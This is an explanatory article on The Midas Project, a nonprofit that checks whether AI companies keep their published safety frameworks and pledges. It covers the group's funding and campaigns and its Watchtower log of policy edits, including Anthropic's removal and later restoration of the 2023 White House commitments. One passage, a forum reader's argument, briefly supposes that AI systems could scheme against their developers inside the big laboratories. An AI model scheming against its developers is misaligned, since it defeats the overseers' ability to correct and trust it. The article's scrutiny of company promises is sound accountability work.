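# The Midas Project: A Watchdog of AI Companies' Policies and Pledges

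## Company promises about AI safety and why outsiders check them

The Midas Project is a small American nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep, change or drop their public promises. Tyler Johnston founded the group, which calls itself a watchdog, in early 2024. Its two main tools are Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' published policies and commitments, and the Seoul Tracker, a report card on safety pledges that sixteen companies made in May 2024.

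Until recently, most of what the public knew about how AI companies handled severe risks came from documents the companies had written themselves or signed voluntarily. These documents differ a good deal in who controls them and what happens if a company ignores them.

### Safety frameworks, usage rules and statements of principle

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests models for severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it does when a model reaches a given risk level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. A company with a framework generally names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it, and commits to certain safeguards once a model has it.

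Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", the safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow a similar pattern with different labels.

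Each AI company writes its own safety framework and can revise it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, eight contain conditions for halting development, and all twelve contain terms for their own revision. Before 2026, no American law required a company to follow its current framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. All four were among the eight companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting development in METR's comparison.

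Usage rules set out what customers may not do with a product, such as design weapons or run a surveillance programme. The company writes them, changes them when it likes and enforces them itself, usually by cutting off an account. Outsiders have no right to make a company keep a ban, but its removal can be the first public sign that the company will now accept work it used to refuse.

Companies also publish pages of values or principles, such as Google's AI Principles. These tend to have the loosest wording, and the company alone writes and revises them. Enforcement rarely comes up, because it is often unclear what would count as a breach.

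Joint pledges differ in that a government publishes the text and several companies sign it, so no single signer can rewrite the official version. A signer can still change the description of the pledge on its own website or stop acting on the pledge. Two such pledges matter most for The Midas Project's work.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary promises. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

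In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They would work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised ways to tell whether sound or images came from an AI system, and public reports on what each significant new model could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

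The scope was narrower than that summary suggests, because where the July text dealt with particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a reworded text issued for the September round, instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. The September wording would therefore have covered a new model that beat its developer's previous best but fell short of GPT-4, which the July wording would have left out.

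Neither version includes a procedure for checking compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, identified one indirect way to enforce the commitments. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has treated companies' failure to keep some public promises as deceptive. But someone would first have to establish what the company had promised and that it had broken the promise.

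Checking these promises is laborious. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from all sixteen companies that signed, up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%; the average was about 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights.

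A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence to give credit. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how, and some of the sixteen companies largely do not develop models. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time. Much of their disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the promises. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to give credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, but another scorer could reasonably have decided otherwise.

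### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024

Ten months after the first White House announcement, companies signed a pledge containing a promise that was easier to check. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China).

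The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies. Each signer agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The framework had to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below that point, and set out what it would do if a model passed it. The signers committed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could reduce its risk enough. They also promised to explain how governments, academics and the public would help judge the risks and the company's adherence to its framework. One sentence lists the eight White House promises as "current best practices".

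*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, when the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. Three days earlier, the British government updated its page to add more organisations. By December 2025, METR counted four late joiners, and its list of companies with a published framework included ten of the original sixteen. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR was comparing policies, not ruling on compliance, so a company's absence from the list is only a reason to look further.

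AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain were announced at the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. But the Seoul text does not assign the institutes, or anyone else, to check the signers' frameworks. It leaves responsibility for adherence to each company's internal governance. A company may also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and the company largely makes that judgment itself.

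Few people were checking unofficially either. When the pledge came out, one close reader of the existing frameworks remarked online that people paid almost no attention to what the documents said or whether the companies were following them. Discussion usually went no further than noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not. When discussion stops there, a company gets as much credit for an empty framework as for a careful one, and it has little to lose by weakening its own.

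### Why a web page is a weak record

People who check a company's promises usually start with its website. The company can reword a sentence or take down a whole page there without notice, and later visitors see only the current version, often with no sign that an earlier one existed. An unannounced change like this is called a silent edit. Anthropic's removal of the White House commitments from its site in 2025 became one of the better-known cases.

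Many unannounced edits are harmless. Companies merge pages, correct mistakes and redesign their sites, and few readers would want an announcement each time. But outsiders can't tell whether an edit reworded a promise or withdrew it unless they can compare the new text with the old.

The Seoul signers reserved the right to change their approaches, but promised to be open about such changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". A silent edit that alters the substance of a safety framework therefore seems to conflict with the pledge. The White House text has no equivalent clause, and the Seoul promise doesn't cover usage rules or statements of principle unless a company makes them part of its approach to severe risks.

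Official pages show that keeping a better record takes little effort. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives its publication date, the date of its last change and a line on what changed. That line mentions "additional organisations" without naming them, but AGORA's copy from September 2024 still lists the original sixteen signatories, so readers can compare the two lists to see who joined later. The Biden administration's pages survive in a government archive, with a notice that some links may no longer work.

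Preserving company documents depends mostly on outsiders. Wang and colleagues complained that companies "often deprecate documents on their websites" or bury important ones several layers deep. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* describes a project that has tracked the terms of generative AI services since November 2025. It checks 56 documents from twelve services twice a day. Researchers have also looked for policy changes in how models behave. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked systems from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues over time and tracked which questions the systems refused. They reported that the method could detect unannounced changes in company policy. It works for rules about what a chatbot will discuss. But changes to a promise to halt development under certain conditions would not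 show up in a model's everyday answers, so detecting them depends largely on keeping copies of the old page.

### What changed with SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gave the safety framework a different legal status from the other texts. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a silent material edit now violates the law. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

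The company still decides most of what the framework contains. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Scott Singer and others, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks. Because a developer sets its own standard, it can lawfully lower that standard as long as it publishes the change, gives its reasons and still covers the subjects that the law lists. Companies also have an incentive to promise less in their frameworks, since they can now be held to those promises in court.

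Most other promises remain voluntary. SB 53 does not make a company's published principles binding or require the company to keep a particular ban in its usage rules. The signers of the White House commitments meant them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not make clear whether a single state's law on catastrophic risk would count.

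Verification is also still developing. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that set up a register of AI auditors and state credentials for some of them. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

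## Founding, funding and the first campaign

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024, almost two years before SB 53. He announced the group that June on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited money and time.

Johnston came from the animal movement. His biography for donors lists Harvard College, The Humane League, which campaigns against factory-farming practices such as battery cages, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat. When he launched The Midas Project, he was also a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, whose members want to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. The Midas Project asked for much less. Its website says it has a "pro-technology attitude" and hopes AI will be a force for good, but objects to companies making nearly all the decisions in private.

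The name comes from King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could no longer touch food or his family. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both used the story to describe an AI system that produces terrible results by pursuing exactly the badly specified goal its makers gave it.

### The method borrowed from animal advocacy

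Johnston based his case for the group on a market failure. In The Midas Project's launch post, he argued that AI companies are in a race, so even the most cautious has to move fast and cut corners. Consumers broadly agree that the risks are serious and want the industry to slow down, but this opinion has little effect on their everyday use of AI products, and they have no obvious way to act on it together as customers. He thought regulation was the most promising remedy, but it was coming too slowly, and the field was so young that nobody knew which safeguards would be most useful. In the meantime, companies would be choosing their own safeguards.

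Animal advocates had already found a way to change companies' decisions. Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals would pick a food company and remind its customers that its eggs came from hens kept in battery cages, a practice most people disliked. The company could end the bad publicity by promising to go cage-free. Johnston credited these campaigns with winning such promises from virtually all American food companies, though he noted in a footnote that it was an open question how fully the companies would keep them.

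Applied to AI, the method starts with a company that lags behind the industry norm. Campaigners ask it to do something specific that its competitors already do, and make refusing increasingly harmful to its reputation until it agrees. The company can't easily dismiss the demand as unrealistic when its rivals have met it. If enough laggards catch up, the more careful companies have to improve further to stand out, and Johnston hoped this would turn into a "race to the top".

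Johnston thought AI activists had not yet tried this approach. Some dismissed voluntary safety frameworks as public relations, and others demanded a worldwide moratorium. He considered much of that work valuable, as his seat on PauseAI's board suggests, but he also saw room for campaigns that pressed one company to make one small change.

His boldest argument drew on the campaigns against genetically modified crops and nuclear power. He wrote that public advocacy played a major role in preventing the widespread adoption of both in the twentieth century, despite huge financial incentives to develop them. This implied that advocacy could also overcome commercial pressure on AI companies. He conceded that both movements had probably gone further than was good for society, but he did not think AI safety campaigners were making the same mistake, mostly because he considered AI unprecedented and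 uniquely dangerous.

These precedents are good evidence that public pressure can be powerful, but weaker evidence that campaigners can control where it leads. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops mostly wanted less of the technology, while The Midas Project wanted companies to keep building AI and test it more carefully, so the cage-free campaigns are the closer parallel.

Readers on the forum also questioned that parallel. One said that animal campaigns seemed to have influenced only companies that sell to the public, whereas the customers for an AI coding tool are mostly other businesses. Johnston replied that the animal groups had done best with foodservice providers, the contractors that supply meals to places like hospitals and universities. These contractors have few customers, and a single contract can be worth millions. The universities and hospitals care about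 animal welfare partly because their students and patients do. He also cited Chicken Watch, a site that tracks companies' welfare pledges, which had counted 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, although some of the manufacturers sell to shoppers under their own brands. The reader conceded the point.

The same reader made another observation that has held up better. The reader suggested that AI companies probably worry less about their public image than food companies do, and more about regulation and losing staff to competitors, so a campaign against them might do better to address employees, investors and policymakers than the public. Johnston welcomed the advice. The group now says on its website that it publishes scorecards and analyses for "regulators, investors, and the wider public", and that it tries to mobilise employees as well as customers.

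### The campaign against Cognition

The group's first target was Cognition, a startup that makes Devin, an AI agent for programming. Devin can browse the web and write and run code, largely without supervision. Cognition was founded in late 2023 and had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $2 billion.

The Midas Project demanded that Cognition publish a safety framework, as the leading developers had done or promised to do. Cognition was not among the companies that had signed the Seoul pledge a few weeks earlier. Johnston could not find a safety policy from the company, and it had not answered the group's emails.

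The campaign had a petition, a page for supporters to share on Twitter, and an online "action hub" that gave volunteers small tasks, such as emailing or phoning people with a stake in the matter. Volunteers needed no experience, and Johnston told them that even a few minutes a week could help. By late 2024 the hub had around 60 users, a small number for a campaign against a $2 billion company.

Several readers liked the idea, but one thought Johnston had picked the wrong company. As this reader understood it, Cognition did not train large models itself. It built software around other companies' models and perhaps adjusted them slightly. The reader gave several reasons to leave such companies alone:

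- Much of the danger from AI systems that scheme against their developers would arise inside the big laboratories, where the companies use their own models for AI research.
- A company like Cognition would probably get bought or fade into irrelevance once the laboratories built their own agents.
- It was unclear whether faster progress on the software around a model was good or bad for safety.

Johnston largely agreed that the large developers mattered more, though he had not thought much about the last point. He started with Cognition because of its size. The resources needed to win a campaign probably grow with the target, and the large developers were among the biggest companies in the world. Cognition made a high-risk product, was far behind on safety and was, he judged, "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Animal advocacy groups had likewise started with local restaurants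 that served foie gras and worked up to McDonald's. There was less time with AI, so he wanted to scale up quickly.

Cognition mostly ignored the campaign. It released an acceptable use policy, which Johnston counted as a response but considered too weak. The policy governed customers, whereas the campaign had asked what Cognition itself did to find out whether its product was dangerous. Outsiders could not learn from a rule against writing malware, for example, whether the company had tested how well Devin could write it. It is also uncertain whether the campaign prompted the policy, since the evidence for the link is Johnston's account and software companies routinely publish usage rules without anyone campaigning for them.

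In late 2024, Johnston appealed for donations on Manifund, a website where small projects raise money. He wrote that the first campaign's weak record was probably the strongest argument against supporting him. The group did not have "a strong track record of success on our key goals", by which he meant important changes in how AI companies govern themselves and evaluate risk. He attributed this to the group's small size and reputation, and suggested that companies do not take the threat to their reputation seriously until a campaign reaches a critical mass.

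He may be right, but the theory is hard to test because a campaigner can explain almost any failure by saying the campaign was still below the threshold. Johnston did say he would consider closing the group or moving to neighbouring issues and strategies if clear signs of impact did not eventually appear. Most of the group's home page is now about investigations and trackers, and Cognition is not mentioned there.

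### The OpenAI petition and the deepfake campaign

The group also joined two campaigns with other organisations in 2024. It co-led a petition that accused OpenAI of slowly abandoning its original safety mission and its nonprofit purpose. Johnston also set up an online form for writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were already looking into OpenAI's plan to convert its nonprofit structure. He wrote in a forum post that he had found almost no earlier grassroots campaigns aimed at state attorneys general, so thoughtful letters might have some influence. He did not expect the officials to block the conversion, but he thought scrutiny could significantly change its terms. In 2025, the group wrote an open letter to OpenAI on the same subject.

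The other campaign called on social media companies to limit the spread of political deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images or recordings. The Midas Project co-signed it and worked on it with Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns on nearer-term harms from AI. Johnston listed both campaigns as work done in his appeal to donors, but claimed no result from either.

### Money and staff

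Johnston said the group had done all of its work since the summer of 2024 with less than $25,000. That work included its campaigns and an early platform for monitoring companies' safety policies. He was the only full-time employee, with help from volunteers.

At the time of the appeal, the group had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year at that scale. Most of its money had come from individuals, largely through word of mouth. Its biggest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. The grant had apparently not arrived yet, so it was probably part of the $50,000.

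Johnston asked for another $119,000, the part of his roughly $150,000 request that the fund had not met. The fund had given him no feedback, so he did not know why it had granted only about a fifth of the total. His priority was to hire a co-founder or programme director, and he thought an extra $30,000 would be enough for a second full-time employee. After that he wanted a full-time campaigner and professional help with the website, which was home-made and, he feared, looked amateurish. The group had just gained tax-exempt status, which most large foundations require before giving money.

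In the autumn of 2025 The Midas Project advertised three posts, all with a deadline of 15 November. Its *Research Specialist* advertisement offered $100,000 to $150,000 a year, and its *Communications Lead* offered $80,000 to $150,000. Its *Program Manager* (2025) offered $80,000 to $130,000 for a generalist at "a watchdog organization in growth mode". Filling all three posts would cost $260,000 to $430,000 a year before benefits, at least ten times what the group had spent in its first months of campaigning.

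The current number of staff is uncertain, since an advertised position may not have been filled. Leighton Woodhouse wrote in his newsletter, in *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, that he now works for The Midas Project making YouTube videos. The group's home page gives no staff total but describes most participants in its campaigns as unpaid volunteers.

Who paid for the expansion is also unclear. The Midas Project does not appear in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), although the Survival and Flourishing Fund is an obvious candidate. The announcement covers most of a $34.33 million round, in which twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, then revised their estimates after discussion. Tallinn decided how much to rely on each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts.

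The fund says this method favours applicants that excite at least one evaluator over those that everyone finds acceptable, which should suit a group as divisive as The Midas Project. The fund was willing to back critics of the industry. It recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which also scrutinises AI companies' safety practices, and $516,000 for Encode, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI.

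The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists applicants that would have received more if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. The Midas Project is not on that list either. These absences don't prove that the fund turned the group down, because the main list is incomplete, the second omits some smaller amounts, and The Midas Project may not have applied. For 2026, the fund planned to announce its recommendations over the autumn and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million.

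The Future of Life Institute is another plausible funder. Its staff interviewed Johnston about using animal-rights tactics on AI companies for the podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, but the interview doesn't show that the institute funded The Midas Project. Its *2025 Grants* describes eight projects without mentioning The Midas Project, but it covers only some of the year's awards.

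A full annual tax return would be the best evidence of the group's total income and spending, which neither its home page nor the grant lists provide. The group's tax number, 99-2326977, appears on a supporter's fundraising page, Beaton's *Join Kay to support The Midas Project*.

### Why some funders stayed away

Johnston warned in the launch post that campaigning against AI laboratories can be "controversial and risky", which makes it hard for some foundations to support. By the end of 2024, people in the funding world had told him that some institutions saw too much reputational and legal risk in the work because it was so adversarial. This was one reason he kept asking individuals for small donations.

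Johnston himself also raised a strategic worry that public attacks might polarise the staff of AI companies and put them off safety concerns altogether. For a foundation that wants engineers at those companies to take the risks seriously, that harm could far outweigh the benefit of getting a usage policy from a startup.

He answered that the method had worked in other movements, that he had practised it in one of them, and that almost nobody was using it against catastrophic risks from AI. He knew of one near exception, ControlAI, but thought its strategy gave companies the wrong incentives.

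He also argued that a small chance of a large effect was worth funding. When forum members voted on how to divide a pot of donations, he ranked his own group first, though he said voting for himself felt "a bit icky" and admitted that the group's record was no stronger than that of many others on the ballot. He explained that most of its value was speculative and that voters would probably underrate a small organisation they knew little about.

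### The funders' other interests and the group's own transparency

Tallinn, the donor behind The Midas Project's largest early grant, has invested in two of the companies that the group watches. Fortune (2020) reported that he was an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google's parent company, and that the experience first made him worry that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

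This is a fair reason to check whether the group goes easy on Anthropic. There is no sign that it has, and in 2025 it publicised that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. A $31,000 grant made through a panel of evaluators would also give little control over the group. Less is known about the individual donors who provided most of the early money, because Johnston has not named them.

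A reader had complained about this kind of secrecy as soon as the group launched. On its website, the group named no staff or supporters and did not say what kind of organisation it was. The reader wrote that, as far as a visitor could tell, The Midas Project might be a competitor of the company it was attacking.

Johnston replied that he was the founder and executive director and had posted the announcement under his own name. As a nonprofit, the group would have to disclose details of its leadership and funding in annual filings. He said that campaign groups such as Greenpeace and the Sunrise Movement usually have no team page, and that he wanted to protect individual contributors because the work could make powerful enemies. He was open to adding a leadership page once the leadership had grown.

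The critic replied that Greenpeace is large and well known, while a new group has to earn its credibility, and that anyone who meant harm could find the names in a minute. Openness about people and funding, the critic added, would also help the group with policymakers. The critic seems to have the stronger argument, because annual filings take time to appear and American law lets a public charity leave its donors' names out of the public copy. The filings could therefore show who ran The Midas Project, but not who funded it.

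In 2025, OpenAI used a subpoena to seek information about the group's backers, a move The Decoder connects to the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. According to Futurism, Johnston denied that the group had ever taken money from Musk and said he would have been "happy to tell you if you asked a single time".

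## How Watchtower records a policy edit and how the news reaches the public

Watchtower is meant to give The Midas Project a record of a promise's original wording, which it needs to show that a company has weakened the promise. By the end of 2024, Johnston was running an early platform for monitoring safety policies. By July 2025, an online list of websites that track AI companies included Watchtower, with the description "tracks changes to AI company policies".

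The Midas Project's home page adds little to that. It omits Watchtower's launch date, the companies and pages it covers, the number of entries and the date of the latest one. It also doesn't explain whether software or volunteers find the changes, who decides which ones matter, or whether entries are rated by severity. The page does explain that when the group finds evidence of "back-tracking or inadequate controls", it documents the problem and publicly presses the company to adopt the safeguards the group wants, continuing until it does.

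The undisclosed details matter because they determine how much readers can conclude from the log, and especially from its silences.

### From a changed page to a log entry

Anyone logging policy edits must first choose which pages to watch. A company can have dozens of candidates, including a safety framework, usage rules, privacy terms, statements of principle, help pages and blog posts.

The next step is to save a copy of each page at regular intervals. Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of generative AI services, does this twice a day. With a monthly check, the log could date an edit only to within a month and would miss any edit the company reversed before the next check.

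Software can then compare each copy with the previous one and mark every word added or removed. This is easy, but it also marks many changes that don't matter. Between August 2025 and July 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced most of the customer stories on the page describing its voluntary commitments. It removed passages about Pfizer and an educational startup and added ones about a partnership with the Gates Foundation and a fellowship programme for nonprofits. The software would flag all of this as readily as a deleted safety promise.

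Somebody has to read the marked changes and pick out the important ones. A watchdog's own views have the most influence at this step, and it would be most useful here to know The Midas Project's rules for choosing them. A group that looks for weakened promises will tend to notice them and may overlook edits that make a promise stronger.

A good entry includes the old and new wording, the dates of the two copies, and a link to a saved copy that neither the company nor the watchdog can alter, so that anyone can repeat the check. Any comment or severity rating should be separate from the quoted text, because readers can agree that a sentence changed and still disagree about whether the change matters.

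### The pledge that disappeared from Anthropic's website

Anthropic's removal of the White House commitments shows what happens once the group finds a change.

The page was only a few months old. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that it detailed 72 promises from the previous 16 months, going back to the White House commitments of July 2023. Anthropic's policy chief described the idea as "Walk the walk when you talk the talk" and thought the page could be the start of an industry standard. The company invited comments from other developers and the wider AI community.

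In an early copy that Anthropic archived, most of the page describes the company's work under headings such as risk assessment and security, and each passage ends with the names of related pledges. The page ends with a numbered list of eight pledges, including the White House commitments of 2023 (number 4) and a separate White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse (number 7).

The list contains the page's only mention of the 2023 commitments, since none of the passages names them as a related pledge. Anthropic could therefore remove the pledge from the page by deleting one list item, without changing any description of its safety work.

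By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website, which The Midas Project pointed out in a series of posts on X. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the group said the deleted material included promises to share information about managing AI risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination. The pledge on sexual images was still there. The article does not explain how the group spotted the deletion.

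Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in the group's thread. "This isn't a change in substance", he wrote, adding that it had caused some confusion and that the company was working on a fix. He also said Anthropic continued to follow the White House commitments.

People of Color in Tech took Clark to mean that the removal was unintentional, but the quotation it gives doesn't fully establish that. An employee could have deliberately deleted the item while tidying the page, without anyone at Anthropic deciding to abandon the pledge. The company had renamed the page from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub", which is consistent with a clumsy reorganisation.

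The reason may also have been political. Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and several technology companies had removed language about diversity from their websites. Anthropic might have wanted less attention on a promise to Biden that mentioned discrimination. It did not remove its other White House pledge, also made under Biden, but that is weak evidence against a political motive because opposing sexual abuse carried little political risk under either president. The public record does not establish which explanation is correct.

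The news had also narrowed by the time it appeared on 6 March. The headline mentioned only bias and discrimination, a natural choice for an outlet that covers race and technology, but the White House commitments also covered testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought that Anthropic had given up its work on bias. Clark's denial was in the article's first paragraph. The article credited The Midas Project with the discovery and didn't mention comparing the old and new pages independently, so the best confirmation of the deletion was Clark's promise to fix it.

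### What happened to the page afterwards

Anthropic restored the pledge in the version of 28 August 2025, again listing the White House commitments as number 4. Since Clark had promised a fix in reply to The Midas Project's posts, the group can reasonably take some credit, although Anthropic might eventually have noticed the gap itself.

It is harder to say when the pledge returned. The early archived copy includes it, but that copy could come from the last weeks before the deletion or from some time after the repair. The copy is dated 19 November 2024, well before the deletion, yet it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025. Anthropic must therefore have edited the page at least ten weeks after the date shown, without updating the date.

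A visitor who trusted the date would have thought that nothing had changed since November. This is a good reason for a log to record when it saved each copy rather than rely on the date a company prints.

Meanwhile, the page took on a more official role. In April 2025 Anthropic filed a report with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects companies' accounts of how they manage AI risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub in answer to a question about how the company defined and classified those risks. Anyone who follows the reference sees whatever the section contains that day.

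The early copy of that section explained that models with certain dangerous abilities would present "intolerable levels of risk" under Anthropic's current safeguards. By 28 August, Anthropic had removed the explanation but still listed the same two areas of concern: AI research without human involvement, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the company made this edit before or after it filed the report.

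Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July 2026. The page still has a section for the list of voluntary commitments, and the text above that section now mentions newer pledges, such as one from the New Delhi AI summit. The text does not mention the 2023 White House commitments, but this is not evidence of a second removal, because it did not mention them in August 2025 either, when they were certainly on the list.

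Anthropic now also offers archived versions of the page for each half-year since January 2025, which makes some of an outside watchdog's work easier. But if each archive preserves the page as it stood on one day, the archives would not show that an item was removed in February and restored in May.

### A changed text and a broken promise

News about a deletion like this one tends to conflate three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that the text changed, that the company gave no notice, and that the company stopped doing what it had promised.

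A log can prove that the text changed by showing two dated copies, provided readers have reason to trust them. In this case, Anthropic did not dispute the deletion.

Showing that the company gave no notice is harder. A log can record that the page itself carried none, but the company might have explained the change in a blog post, a newsletter or an email to customers. In this case the evidence is fairly good, because Clark had every reason to mention any earlier announcement, and the quoted part of his reply mentions none. But Anthropic wasn't necessarily trying to conceal the change. Swift wrote that it had "quietly published" the page in the first place, when it had nothing to hide and was asking for comments.

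The deletion is very weak evidence that Anthropic stopped keeping the promises. The White House had published the official text, so the pledge did not depend on Anthropic's website, and nothing in it required signers to display it. To find out whether the company's conduct had changed, someone would have had to check, for example, whether Anthropic still shared information about risks with other developers or still published research on bias.

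Anthropic says it did both. In August 2025 it described its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards, and its research on discriminatory outputs. The July 2026 version has similar passages. These are some evidence, but the company wrote them. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on these commitments only up to the end of 2024, so their scores don't cover the period after the deletion. Repeating the scoring with later evidence would be a much better test than rereading the list.

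The deletion still mattered, even if Anthropic's conduct did not change. The page existed so that people could compare the company's actions with its promises. A reader who visited while the pledge was missing would not have known to check whether Anthropic was keeping it.

### When an edit looks like a retreat

Comparing Anthropic's archived copies reveals several other changes. Whether or not Watchtower has logged them, they are useful test cases because some look alike but mean quite different things.

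One edit concerns model documentation. In the early copy, Anthropic wrote that it published a detailed model card, or an addition to an existing one, "with each new model release". By August 2025 the text had become "each new model family release". The extra word seems to let Anthropic publish less, since a family can contain several models, but another passage in the early copy already limited model cards to new families. The edit therefore resolved a contradiction in favour of the weaker version. An entry that quoted only the changed sentence would be accurate but would overstate the retreat.

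A second edit concerns elections. The early copy described Anthropic's usage rules as banning "activities related to political campaigns or elections". The August 2025 version mentions only "disruptive and deceptive" activities related to elections. This appears to narrow the ban, since an honest campaign leaflet falls under the first description but not the second. But both passages summarize a separate document, the Usage Policy, and concluding that Anthropic had relaxed the ban would require comparing the old and new versions of that policy.

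The change to the policy on user data is more serious. In the early copy, Anthropic stated that by default it did not train its models on anything customers typed or received, including customers on free accounts. By July 2026, it told customers they could opt out of model training in their settings. An opt-out is only necessary if the company trains on the data of people who don't object, at least for some types of account, so this new wording does indicate a change in conduct.

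Promises can also move from one document to another. The early copy says that the Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The July 2026 version mentions only chemical and biological weapons in connection with that policy. Someone following the policy alone would see two categories disappear, but all four are covered by the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 and uses to comply with SB 53. The promises about radiological and nuclear risks may therefore have firmer legal backing than before. The new framework may also require less once a model becomes dangerous, and only a comparison of the two documents would show whether it does.

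### What a log of edits misses

Watchtower's log can include changes only to pages that someone has added to its list. Unless that list is published, a reader who finds no entry for a company cannot tell whether its policies stayed the same or its pages were not monitored. New pages are a particular problem because a company can put a weaker policy at a new address and leave the old page unchanged. In August 2025, Anthropic's page linked to a copy of the Responsible Scaling Policy with the date 15 October 2024 in its file name. If Anthropic creates a new file for each version, software that monitored only the old file would not detect a revision.

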